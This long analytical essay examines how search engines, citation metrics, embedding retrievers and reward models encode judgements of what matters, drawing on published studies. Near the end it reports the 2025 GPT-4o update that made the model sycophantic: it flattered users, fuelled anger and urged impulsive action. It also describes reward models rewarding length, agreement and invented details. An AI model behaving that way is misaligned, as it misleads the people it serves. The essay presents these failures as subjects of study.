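Under the isomorphism axiom, a page's rank depends only on the pattern of links. This prevents the search engine's staff from favouring their friends' pages, and it lets a student's page rank above a government's. But it also means that a page of medical advice and a page of medical fraud rank equally if the same pattern of links leads to each.

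The self-edge axiom is harder to defend because it lets a page raise its rank by linking to itself. In the three-page web without random jumps, A and C tie at 0.4 and B has 0.2. Adding a link from A to itself raises A's score to 0.5 and lowers C's to 0.333.

PageRank gives more weight to links from pages with higher scores, which helps prevent people from gaining influence just by creating more pages. Random jumps weaken this protection because they give every new page a small score of its own, which it can pass on through its links. Someone who creates a thousand pages that all link to a shop can therefore raise the shop's score a little more than they could with one page. This is one reason a trade in link spam exists.

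Collapsing may be the most disputable of the five, though it seems innocent. Suppose two medical associations each link only to the same vaccine guide, and different hospitals link to each association. PageRank gives the guide no more credit than if all the hospitals linked to a single association. Yet a patient who asks for a second opinion before surgery evidently values independent agreement in itself.

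Using links also commits PageRank to counting only the opinions of people who publish. A man on dialysis may have read a hundred pages about his condition and know which ones helped, but if he has no website, PageRank does not count his opinion. In 1998 this left out nearly everyone, and academic citation still leaves out the nurses, engineers and teachers who use research without writing any.

Ranking by links and citations also counts criticism as endorsement. An article that links to a false claim to refute it raises the score of the page that makes the claim. Garfield wanted citations listed so that scholars could find a paper's critics, but a score that adds up citations counts the critical ones in the paper's favour.

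Older work usually has an advantage because links and citations take time to accumulate and a paper can cite only earlier work. Maslov and Redner compare a paper's PageRank to a "lifetime achievement award". They also describe an alternative called CiteRank, in which the imaginary surfers tend to start from recent papers, as real physicists do, and then follow references back. CiteRank puts Slater's paper 133rd instead of ninth. A paper can be important because it shaped physics over a century, which PageRank reflects better, or because physicists are using it now, which CiteRank reflects better. But plain citation counts underrate many old landmark papers, because fewer scientists were around to cite them at the time and because authors stop citing a discovery once it is in the textbooks.

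### Who gains when links decide

In *Shaping the web*, first published in 2000, Introna and Nissenbaum (2007) argued that search engines raise political as well as technical questions. They found that engines systematically excluded some kinds of sites and gave prominence to others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. They thought this ran against the ideals that had won the web so much support, and they wanted engines to disclose their ranking rules. *Searching Web Equality*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the article, describes the sites that gained as "popular, wealthy, and powerful".

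Introna and Nissenbaum also doubted that the market would correct the bias. There is good reason to share their doubt, because a user who never sees a page cannot know it is missing and so has no reason to switch to an engine that would have shown it.

Granka (2010) revisited these worries ten years later, asking which still applied, and called for a new approach to measuring diversity in online search. *Does Google shape what we know?* replies more directly, arguing that search engines only channel people's attention. It describes Google as an odd sort of democracy in which a machine rules but users determine the outcome. That description fits a ranking based on clicks better than one based on links, because PageRank relies on links made by people who create web pages, and it gives some of those links far more weight than others.

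Deepak P and colleagues centre their critique on this inequality. PageRank scores every page before anyone types a query, so a page with many links can outrank one that answers the query better. It also gives owners of high-scoring pages more influence over which other pages rank highly. They argue that this turned links into a commodity. The links that count come from other people's pages, so guides to "link building" advise page owners to ask for links or buy them, and effort that could have gone into writing something useful goes into marketing.

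They also doubt that people judge relevance by combining a fixed importance score with a match to the query. They think engineers adopted this split because it makes searching faster. They sketch an alternative engine that would give pages visibility in proportion to how useful they are for a given need, which resembles the proportional rule for sharing exposure among job applicants.

Their argument is theoretical. How often a well-linked page displaces a more useful one depends on how heavily a search engine weights links, and in 2010 Franceschet already described PageRank as one of many signals Google used. The point about money is harder to dismiss. The case for relying on links was that making them takes effort and that they come from people who know the subject. When links are sold, the owner of the page seeking a higher ranking pays for them, and a link shows only that the owner could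 pay.

### Do citations track scholarly worth?

This view should hold up best for academic papers, because scholars rarely buy citations outright and most of them know their subject. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) tested it in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, using projects in which researchers had repeated published experiments from leading psychology, economics and general science journals. Papers whose results failed to replicate had more citations than papers whose results held up. The gap did not close after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations to the failed papers acknowledged the failure, which is the problem Garfield set out to solve in 1955.

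Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals apply lower standards when a result is more interesting. They also note that experts are good at predicting which results will replicate, but citations did not reflect this knowledge. A defender of citations can answer that authors cite a paper for many reasons, and that a mistaken paper may still have opened up a good question. This is true, and it means that a citation shows a paper was useful to someone's argument, not that it was right. Maslov and Redner had warned that every citation measure so far devised tracks popularity, which need not coincide with "intrinsic intellectual value".

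Language models appear to have learned these habits. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2024), Algaba and colleagues hid the references in papers from leading AI conferences and asked models including GPT-4 to suggest a reference for each gap. The suggestions resembled the original references but favoured highly cited papers more strongly. This bias remained after the researchers controlled for year of publication, venue, number of authors and title length. Even the references that the models invented had the characteristics of real ones. The models worked from memory, without a search tool, so the result does not directly apply to assistants that look papers up.

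### Scientific taste, as citations define it

The models in that experiment picked up their preference for much-cited work as a side effect of training. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, set out to teach it. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose research ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and they define a paper's impact as its expected citations, added up over all future years:

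I(p) = Σ expected citations to p in year t

On this definition, a model has good judgement if it can tell which of two papers has the larger I. Tong and colleagues appeal to David Hume, who thought that qualified judges could set a standard of taste by agreeing with one another, and they treat citations as the verdict of a scientific community. The analogy is loose because a citation count includes everyone who publishes, not only qualified judges.

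Researchers built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and around the same date, with one paper in each pair having significantly more citations. They trained a model to read both titles and abstracts, reason about them, and choose a paper, rewarding it when it chose the one with more citations. The 30-billion-parameter version reached 82.7% accuracy on 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training and slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 Thinking at 81.6%. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the more cited paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%.

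The skill carried over to other measures. Without further training, the model picked the paper with the better peer-review scores in 88.5% of pairs from a machine-learning conference, up from 76.8%. It also picked the paper with more online attention in 86.3% of pairs, up from 78.1%. The peer-review result suggests it had also learned something reviewers care about. The online-attention result fits Maslov and Redner's warning, since a model that has learned what gets noticed would do well on all three tests.

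A common complaint about citation counts is that they differ between fields. By Maslov and Redner's figures, a paper in the life sciences collects about six citations on average and a paper in mathematics less than one, so a model trained on raw counts would learn to treat mathematics as hardly important. Tong and colleagues answer this well by matching pairs of papers by field and date, which removes most of the difference. In further tests they matched papers by author and institution, or by topic, and training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points. They concede that these controls cannot remove every bias, and that some papers become influential only after years of neglect.

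Matching papers by subject does not address the complaint that the more citable of two papers may not be the better one. In an example from Tong and colleagues, the model correctly favours a paper on an optimization method over one on generating training data. Its reasoning has headings for publication date, topic, practical impact, research dynamics and "citation momentum", but none for whether the results are correct. If unreliable findings attract more citations in the training data, as they did in the replication projects, a model that learned the pattern perfectly would favour them.

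"Taste" here therefore means skill at predicting what colleagues will take up, which is useful to a student choosing a thesis topic. But when people say that a scientist has taste, they usually also mean that she can see the worth of work her colleagues are ignoring. The citation definition leaves no room for good work that is never likely to be cited.

The definition matters more when the judge is used to train another model. Tong and colleagues used a smaller version of the judge, with 4 billion parameters and 77.3% accuracy, to train a second model to propose research ideas. The second model wrote several ideas for each starting paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. Three other language models then compared the second model's ideas from before and after training, and chose the later ones 81.5% of the time.

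Much of that gain had little to do with citations, since the figure was already 73.0% when the judge was an ordinary model that had never seen the citation data. No one has carried out the proposed research, so the 81.5% reflects language models' predictions of its impact.

Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, apply the same standard to peer review. They worry that reviewers reject papers that later turn out to be influential, and that AI reviewers trained to imitate people will repeat the mistake. Their model first learned from the reviews of 16,861 AI papers. They then trained it on accepted papers with a reward based on citations, where the ideal rating out of ten is

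target = min(10, citations / 5)

and the reward falls by 1.8 for every point by which the model's rating misses the target. A paper with 50 citations thus deserves a perfect ten, and one with 20 deserves a four, however careful it is. Ratings of seven or more for papers with over 150 citations earn a bonus.

Rasool and colleagues tested the model on 2,365 papers that conferences had rejected and other venues later published. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.612 with later citations. Among the 1,000 most cited papers, the correlation was 0.776, compared with 0.492 for the original reviewers. Unlike Tong and colleagues, they did not adjust the reward for field or year. The ratings of an adjusted version they tried correlated only slightly better with each paper's standing within its own field and year (0.641, compared with 0.623 for the unadjusted version), so the omission seems to have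 mattered little.

It is less clear that the reviewers were wrong. Simple statistical methods without a language model also beat the reviewers, reaching a correlation of 0.53 on the same 1,000 papers. The most likely explanation is that reviewers were rating the paper in front of them, not trying to predict citations, and its authors may have improved it before publishing it elsewhere. Rasool and colleagues accept that their results do not show that any rejection was a mistake, and that training a model on citations and then grading it on citations is circular.

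The model would also save few papers from rejection. Of the 211 rejected papers that later collected at least 29 citations, it rated 9.5% at seven or higher, while reviewers had rated 1.4% that high. Rasool and colleagues want editors to treat the score as an optional flag and never as a reason to accept or reject a paper. They expect that authors would rewrite titles and abstracts to raise their scores if editors were required to use them, but they have not tested how easily scores can be raised this way.

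## The view that likeness to a query or to past choices shows what matters

To rank by similarity, a search engine compares pages with the user's query, and a recommender compares items with the user's past choices. A web page that nobody links to can come first in such a ranking, although it gets the minimum score under PageRank, and so can a paper published last week that has no citations. Ranking this way makes sense if what matters to people resembles what they have asked for or chosen before.

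### Matching texts and matching people

Suppose a beekeeper types "why do my bees die in late winter". A search engine that matches words could miss a page headed "Colony losses in February", though it may be just what she needs. An embedding model avoids this problem by turning each text into a list of numbers, from a few hundred to about four thousand. Engineers train the model on pairs of texts that belong together, adjusting it until the two lists in each pair are close. The search engine computes lists for all its pages in advance, computes one for the query, and returns the pages whose lists are closest to the query's. Engineers call such a system a dense retriever.

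Collaborative filtering recommends what similar people liked. It works from a table of which users chose which items and needs no description of the items. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, analyse a simple version. The model gives every item an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and a user's embedding is the sum of the embeddings of the items she has chosen. To score a new item for her, the model takes the dot product of the two embeddings, multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. For a user at (3, 1) and a film at (1, 2), the score is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. Training adjusts the numbers until these scores reproduce the table as closely as possible. Two films' embeddings therefore end up close together if the same people watched them, even if one film is a western and the other a documentary.

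The main attraction of both methods is that the user's own query or past choices set the standard. The company doesn't have to decide whether bees matter more than football, and a beekeeper can get a good answer without sharing the majority's interests. If a retired hobbyist's page matches her query, it can come first even with no links to it and three readers a year. Collaborative filtering is less good at finding such obscure items, because if nobody has watched a film, it has no data for matching that film to users.

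### What the cosine rewards

Many retrievers measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two embeddings divided by both of their lengths:

cosine(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In a simplified example, each embedding has two numbers, the first for winter bee deaths and the second for everything else. Single numbers in real embeddings rarely have such a plain meaning. A beekeeper's query about winter bee deaths is (1, 0). A forum post that merely repeats her question is (1, 0.1). A long page that explains how colonies starve, along with much else about hives, is (1, 1).

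forum post: 1 / (1 × 1.005) = 0.995

long page: 1 / (1 × 1.414) = 0.707

The post ranks first, though she learns nothing from it. Without the division by length, the post and the page would both score 1, so the page ranks lower only because it also contains other material. Ranking by similarity equates being about a subject with being useful to someone who asks about it.

Dividing by length, as cosine similarity does, serves a purpose. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a review of search methods, warns of hidden documents that cannot be the closest match to any query. Suppose an engine ranks by plain dot product, all queries consist of positive numbers, and there are three pages at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). A query (a, b) gives them scores of a, b and 0.4 × (a + b). The larger of a and b is always at least half of a + b, so the third page never comes first. Under cosine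 similarity, it can come first if someone types a query that points in its direction. Whether obscure items can surface therefore depends on a detail of the formula that users don't see.

Collaborative filtering uses a person's past choices to rank what he sees now, even if he no longer wants what he used to choose. Suppose a man who has watched 300 whisky reviews gives up drinking and watches five videos about staying sober. If whisky reviews are at (1, 0), sobriety videos are at (0, 1), and his embedding is the sum of the videos he has watched, then he is at (300, 5), and the next whisky review scores 60 times as high as the next sobriety video. His history records a desire that, in Frankfurt's terms, he now wants not to have. Unless the service lets him correct that record, he has to watch 295 more sobriety videos before the two score equally. Designers can give recent choices more weight,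 but then they are deciding how quickly a change in a person should affect what he is shown. Other people's choices also affect his recommendations because they determine each video's embedding, so if whisky drinkers often watch videos of horse-betting tips, he will be shown those too.

### Alike in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that we say almost nothing when we call two things similar unless we add in what respect, since "anything is in some way like anything else". He also argued that no pair of things is more alike than any other if we count the properties they share, treating every possible class of things, such as the class of red things, as a property. In a universe of n things, any two belong together to 2ⁿ⁻² classes, so every pair shares the same number. If there are only three things, for example, any two share two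 classes, one holding just that pair and one holding all three.

Some properties must therefore count for more than others, and Goodman considered weighting them by importance. But he called importance "a highly volatile matter" that varies with every shift of context and interest. Designers use similarity as a substitute for importance, but they have to judge which properties are important before they can measure similarity.

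In one of Goodman's examples, a bystander at an airport check-in may group the bags by colour and shape, the pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination. In another, the first two of three glasses hold clear liquid and the third holds red. The first two look most alike, but the first contains water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water with a drop of vegetable dye, so to a thirsty person the first and third are more alike.

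Psychologists have since written exact formulas for similarity in which the context sets the weight of each feature. Similarity is therefore not too vague to define, as critics had charged, but someone still has to supply the weights. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (2024) discusses the argument that Goodman's problem returns in an embedding space as the question of how to select the dimensions.

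The people who choose the training pairs decide what counts as similar. The builders of Contriever, a widely used retriever, counted two passages as belonging together if they came from the same document. Other teams train on MS MARCO, a collection of queries to Microsoft's Bing with passages that people have marked as relevant. A passage can be close to a query under the first rule and far from it under the second. Some engineers say that there is no neutral standard. *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (2022) cites Goodman and asks whether "Jack loves Jill" and "Mary loves chocolates" are similar. Its models did better than earlier ones at search but worse on tests of sentence similarity, possibly because those tests define similarity in a way the models were not optimized for.

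Steck and colleagues at Netflix found that cosine similarity can be arbitrary in a more basic way. For example, a recommender might place two films at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a user at (1, 0.5), which gives the films scores of 1.5 and 0.5. Dividing every film's second number by 10 and multiplying every user's second number by 10 moves the films to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) and the user to (1, 5), but leaves every score unchanged. The cosine between the two films, however, rises from 0 to 0.98, so films that looked unrelated now look nearly identical. Rescaling the first number instead makes the cosine −0.98, so the films look nearly opposite.

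Steck and colleagues prove that one common way of training does not determine this scaling. Under one extreme choice, every item is similar only to itself. They also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five known groups, and different reasonable scalings gave very different results for which items belonged together. The problem arises when engineers reuse the embeddings for a purpose the model wasn't trained for, such as a row of titles "similar to" the one just watched. It does not affect a service that ranks by the dot products it trained the model to produce. A second common training method gives a single answer, though nobody has shown that it is the best one. Engineers can also train for cosine similarity from the start. The proofs cover only simple linear models. Steck and colleagues expect the same problem or a worse one in deep networks, but they did not test any.

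The most direct answer to Goodman is to have someone state the respect in which things are being compared. *Out-of-the-Box Conditional Text Embeddings from Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that puts a condition into the instruction, so that the same text gets a different embedding depending on the condition. *The Critical Role of Aspects in Measuring Document Similarity* (2026) proposes selecting the passages in two documents that relate to a named aspect and computing the cosine similarity of those passages alone. The pilot could then compare bags by weight and the passenger could compare them by destination. This works for users who know which aspect they care about and name it.

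### Do retrievers find the answer or the echo?

The forum post that outranks the useful page is invented, but Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* that real retrievers behave much the same way. They used Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked individual facts, so they knew which sentence answered each question. For each test, they took 250 questions, built pairs of documents that differed in one respect, and compared the scores the retrievers gave them.

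Retrievers gave higher scores to a sentence containing the answer than to the same sentence followed by the rest of its article. They also scored documents higher for giving the answer early, repeating the name in the question, or spelling it the same way. Most retrievers gave a higher score to a document whose opening sentence contained the answer than to an otherwise identical one whose opening sentence did not. The basic version of Contriever was an exception, unsurprisingly, since its builders never trained it on questions and answers.

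Fayyaz and colleagues then combined these biases. In one example, the question was who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. One document repeated the game's title and said it had received mixed reviews. The other named the publisher, Ubisoft, in the middle of eight sentences about a town in Nigeria. Across eight retrievers, the document with the answer ranked higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of such pairs. The test is deliberately unfair, since hardly any real page puts a fact in such irrelevant text. Still, a person who wanted to know the publisher would easily choose the right document. Spammers could also exploit these biases. When the researchers added a false answer to the repetitive document, the retrievers ranked it above the document with the true answer every time.

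Retrievers can also favour answers that their underlying language model already rates as likely, so similarity does not take only the user's own words as the standard. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested eight retrievers for this bias. For the question of which country Mukul Roy is a citizen of, they compared "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" with the same sentence about Bulgaria. Both sentences fit the question equally well, so a retriever that matched only the question would choose each about half the time. The eight retrievers chose the expected answer in 62.5% to 94.6% of 1,000 pairs.

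Preferring India in the first test could be defended, since India is the right answer, but the result of the second test is harder to defend. That test compared pairs such as "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria", which is false but addresses the question, and "Mukul Roy died in India", which does not address it. Retrievers ranked the sentence that did not address the question higher in 36.6% to 65.0% of cases. The highest figure came from the largest model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and rose to 75.0% for the half of the facts on which the model leaned most strongly towards the expected answer. In a separate test on questions with several correct answers, all the retrievers favoured the answers their models already seemed to have learned.

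These percentages come from one-sentence passages written to a template, and Avigad and colleagues included only facts where the model favoured the expected answer, so the rates would differ in ordinary searches. But the direction of the effect is clear, and it weakens the case for similarity. A beekeeper looking for alternatives to the standard mite treatment may get the standard treatment first because it appeared so often in the model's training data, so popularity can affect the ranking even when no clicks or links are counted.

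### What one list of numbers cannot do

Better training might reduce these biases, but Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that no training can remove every limit. Suppose a collection has n documents, and for every possible set of k documents there should be some query that puts exactly those k on top, with a gap of at least 2γ between their scores and the rest. Then the number of dimensions d, meaning the length of each embedding, must satisfy

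d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. The proof shows that queries for different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, and only so many points can keep that distance from one another in d dimensions. With a gap of 0.2, which is about standard, a million documents and sets of 100 need at least 425 dimensions, and sets of 1,000 need at least 3,296. Most web-scale search uses fewer than 1,000. When embeddings are too short, some sets of documents cannot come out on top whatever the user types.

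Most of those sets would be useless. Weller and colleagues answer that people increasingly ask questions that combine unrelated criteria, such as a request for novels that are either from 1849 or by George Sand. Their theorem does not show which questions will fail, and it does not cover searches where a few mistakes are acceptable.

They also built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short descriptions of what invented people like and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?". Each question had two correct answers. The best embedding models placed at most about 20% of the correct people in their first 100 results, while BM25, an older method that matches words, scored almost perfectly. But matching words doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers replaced the things people liked with synonyms in a version with 46 people, BM25's score fell by more than 89% and a Qwen3 embedding model's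 score fell by 39%.

The theorem does not fully explain these failures. Weller and colleagues fitted the 46-person version into 12 dimensions by adjusting the vectors directly, yet models with thousands of dimensions could not solve it. Much of the difficulty must come from how the models turn language into numbers.

### The reply that similarity only draws up a shortlist

Engineers who use embeddings can answer much of this well, because similarity only has to supply the candidates, as the fast filter does in a feed. A slower model can then read each candidate alongside the query and judge whether it helps. In the 46-person test, Weller and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro all the descriptions and all 1,000 questions at once, and it answered every question correctly.

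But if the first stage finds only 20% of the right documents, as in the full LIMIT test, even a perfect judge misses the other 80%.

The reply also changes the target from relevance to usefulness. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, trace this distinction to the information scientist William Cooper, who in 1971 separated whether a document is about the subject of a query from whether it is useful to the person asking. Researchers mostly optimized for relevance because annotators can judge it from the text, while usefulness depends on the person's situation and task. Now that language models often read the retrieved passages and write the answer, researchers can measure a different kind of usefulness, which is whether a passage improves the model's answer.

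Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define it as a difference in accuracy:

usefulness = accuracy with the passage − accuracy without any passage

They measured this for four models on factual questions. In two of the three collections they compared, only about half the passages people had marked as relevant were useful to a given model. Sometimes the model could already answer the question, and sometimes it could not use a passage that contained the answer. For Qwen3-32B, the largest of the four, the results on real Google queries were as follows.

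| Passages given to the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 34.5% |
| The 20 most similar to the query | 64.1% |
| Those that people had marked as relevant | 73.6% |
| Only the useful ones among the 20 | 78.4% |

The last row supports the shortlist reply, since removing the useless passages raised accuracy by 14 points without any new search. But the researchers identified the useful passages by checking the model's answers against the correct ones, which a working system cannot do. When the models picked out useful passages themselves, they scored between 39% and 54% overall on a measure where 100% is a perfect selection. They answered best with passages that a stronger model had picked. All four models were small by the standards of late 2026, so today's best models may well judge better.

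A working system can still learn from past questions with known answers. *LURE-RAG* (2026) trained a small second-stage ranker on which documents had helped the answering model, and this kind of ranking consistently beat ranking by relevance across the models and datasets tested. The second stage of the reply is therefore sound where known answers are available for training.

The beekeeper's question has no single correct answer to score against, because the right advice depends on her hives, her weather and how much time she has. The accuracy measure gives no credit to a passage that confirms what the model would have said anyway, although she might value it as a source she can check. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that passages can help in ways their measure leaves out, including by letting readers trace where an answer came from. Someone would have to ask her, or a judge standing in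 for her, whether a passage was useful.

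## The view that judges' preferences show what matters: raters, reward models and generated answers

A company can pay someone to read an answer and judge whether it would help the beekeeper. Google does this with its search results, and AI companies train their assistants on such judgements. Defenders of this approach think a considered judgement of a whole answer is better evidence of its worth than a click, a link or a resemblance to the query.

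### What Google asks its raters to value

Google works with more than 10,000 raters around the world, according to Cyrus Shepard, whose newsletter advises website owners on search. Raters give each page they assess a Page Quality score for the page itself and a Needs Met score for how well it answers a particular query. A government leaflet on registering beehives might deserve a high Page Quality score but a very low Needs Met score when the query comes from someone whose bees are dying.

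Raters judge quality largely by experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness, the criteria set out in Grounding Page's *Google Search Quality Rater Guidelines*. Google sets a stricter standard for "Your Money or Your Life" topics, such as health and finance. In 2022 it defined these topics mainly by how much harm a page could do to individuals or society. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality rater guidelines update* (2022) reported that Google also told raters to put expertise, authoritativeness and trust above all other factors for the most sensitive of these topics. An amateur's page about insulin is therefore much less likely to score well than one about jam.

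One heading in Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2019) reads "Raters Must Represent the User". This can conflict with the stricter standard. A man with cancer who searches for reasons to refuse chemotherapy might be happiest with a page that the standard rates lowest, and harm to society falls partly on people other than the searcher. Google has decided that safety matters more than what the searcher hoped to find. Few people would object in this case, but it is Google's value judgement, and the raters only apply it.

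Google uses the ratings to improve its formulas, and they do not directly set a page's position. John Mueller of Google wrote in May 2026 that the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Search Quality Raters Guidelines Not A Guide For Search Rankings* (2026) quoted the remark and added that the guidelines are still a guide to the pages Google wants to rank. In September 2025 Google added examples for rating AI Overviews, the AI-written answers it places above its results, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*.

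### What a judge can see

A judge reads the whole text before deciding, so she can help tell true headlines from false ones, which click rates alone can't do. She can also weigh reasons. If one page blames mites for a beekeeper's losses and another explains how to tell mites from starvation by looking at the dead bees, she can prefer the second because it lets the beekeeper check the cause.

A company can also choose its judges, such as kidney specialists for questions about kidneys, and give them a written standard. Outsiders can read such a standard and object to a particular line, which they can't do with preferences inferred from millions of people's clicks.

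Judges are slow and expensive, though, and an AI assistant may write millions of answers a day. AI companies therefore train a second model, called the reward model, to predict what judges would say.

### From choices to a score

Engineers start by having an assistant write two answers to the same question, and a judge picks the better one. The engineers collect many such choices and train a reward model to give each answer a number, adjusting it until the gap between two numbers predicts how often judges prefer one answer to the other. Then the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the engineers update the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

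The formula that links scores to choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. In the form that *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives, written out in full, it is

probability that a judge prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being preferred. If 60% of judges prefer A, its score should be higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. If 90% prefer A, the gap should be ln(9), or about 2.20. The predictions depend only on these gaps, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them. A high score therefore means that judges tend to prefer an answer to its rivals, which may all be bad.

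The choices can also come from sources other than paid judges. Tong and colleagues trained their model for judging research ideas in a similar way, but used citation counts to pick the winner in each pair of papers.

### What the score assumes

A system that maximizes the score gives answer A every time, even though 40% of the judges preferred B. The reward model's scores reflect this disagreement quite accurately, as a gap of 0.41, but the maximizing step uses only which score is higher, not the size of the gap.

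In practice engineers usually hold the assistant back by subtracting a penalty when its answers drift from those of the model they started with. If the starting model gave A and B equally often, the best policy under the usual penalty gives them in the ratio

A : B = e^(0.41/β) : 1

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, the ratio is 1.5 to 1, and the assistant gives A 60% of the time, just as the judges did. With β at 0.1, the ratio is about 58 to 1, and it gives A 98% of the time. How much of a minority's taste survives therefore depends on a setting that engineers normally choose for other reasons, such as keeping the text fluent.

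The hundred people who searched for "jaguar" raised the same problem for search engines, but a search engine can list a page about the animal second. An assistant writes a single answer instead of a list. It can mention both meanings or ask which one the person meant, but only if judges reward it for doing so.

The formula also gives the same result for very different kinds of disagreement. A gap of 0.41 could mean that every judge finds A and B nearly equal and would choose A six times out of ten. It could also mean that 60% of judges are experienced beekeepers who always want the technical answer, A, while 40% are beginners who can't follow it. Always giving A does little harm in the first case, but in the second it leaves every beginner without an answer they can understand.

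A single scale can't represent some sets of preferences. Suppose three judges rank three answers as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two of the judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so the model predicts an even split on every pair, although the judges actually split two to one.

A company that uses these scores treats its judges as representative of everyone who will read the answers. A few hundred people paid to compare texts will differ from the users in age, country, patience and knowledge of the subject. The company can recruit more widely, but it still has to decide what ratio of beginners to experts to use.

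The least visible weakness of judges' preferences is that they often don't reflect what an answer leaves out. Suppose two answers about why honeybee colonies die in winter both discuss mites and neither mentions starvation. The judge's choice between them gives no information about the omission. Even if one answer does mention starvation, a judge who doesn't keep bees may not see why that matters. She can penalize a clumsy sentence when she reads it, but she has to know a fact already to penalize an answer for omitting it.

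### What reward models favour

Reward models also learn to reward features that judges never meant to reward, the best known being length. Judges pick the longer of two answers more often than not, according to the evidence surveyed in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), so a model can predict many of their choices by measuring length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes how models trained on preferences can also favour bullet points where prose would suit better, answers that agree with the user, and broad statements that touch on many aspects of a question but give no concrete information. The survey in *Reward Bias Substitution* also lists overconfidence, redundant white space and invented supporting details.

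Some of these preferences are partly justified, since a longer answer often contains more content. *One Bias After Another* (2026) separated length from content by using mathematics questions, whose answers can be short or wordy and still be correct. An older reward model, built on the language model DeBERTa, rewarded wordiness, while the best newer models can overcorrect and penalize it.

Corrections can also do damage elsewhere. *Reward Bias Substitution* mainly argues that removing one bias tends to push the training towards another. It cites a study of two methods that weakened the link between length and reward. Both made the reward model worse at predicting judges' choices overall and more than doubled its failures on questions where the judges had preferred the longer answer.

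Many engineers now use written checklists instead of a simple choice between two answers. A checklist can penalize the omissions its writer thought of. For the beekeeper's question, it could include "mentions starvation", and an answer that left this out would lose points. But in one study that *Reward Bias Substitution* cites, criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, and answers that met more of them tended to be longer. Training on such a checklist rewards an assistant for including everything and gives it little reward for leaving anything out, although deciding what to leave out is a large part of judging importance.

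### When the users were the judges

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

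OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and helpful and whether users like them. One update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreement, and the company's early assessment was that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

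Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations were favourable, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the experts' concerns and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

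A defender of judges' preferences could reply that a quick thumbs-up or thumbs-down is hardly a considered judgement. OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), supports this reply. In it, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On this reading, the thumbs ratings were closer to likes on a feed than to a rater's report, and the failure should be grouped with those of ranking by engagement.

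That reply is fair, but it doesn't cover everything that happened. The users had read the whole answer, they were the people it was for, and many of them sincerely preferred it. A person who has just quarrelled with her sister may rate "you were right to be furious" above "she may have misunderstood you". To call her verdict mistaken, OpenAI needed a standard independent of it. OpenAI also conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". This is the same problem as the 40% who preferred B, on a much larger scale.

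### Written values

OpenAI already had such a standard. Its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, discouraged sycophancy before the update went out. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the episode as an example of the gap between what developers promise in such documents and what their models do.

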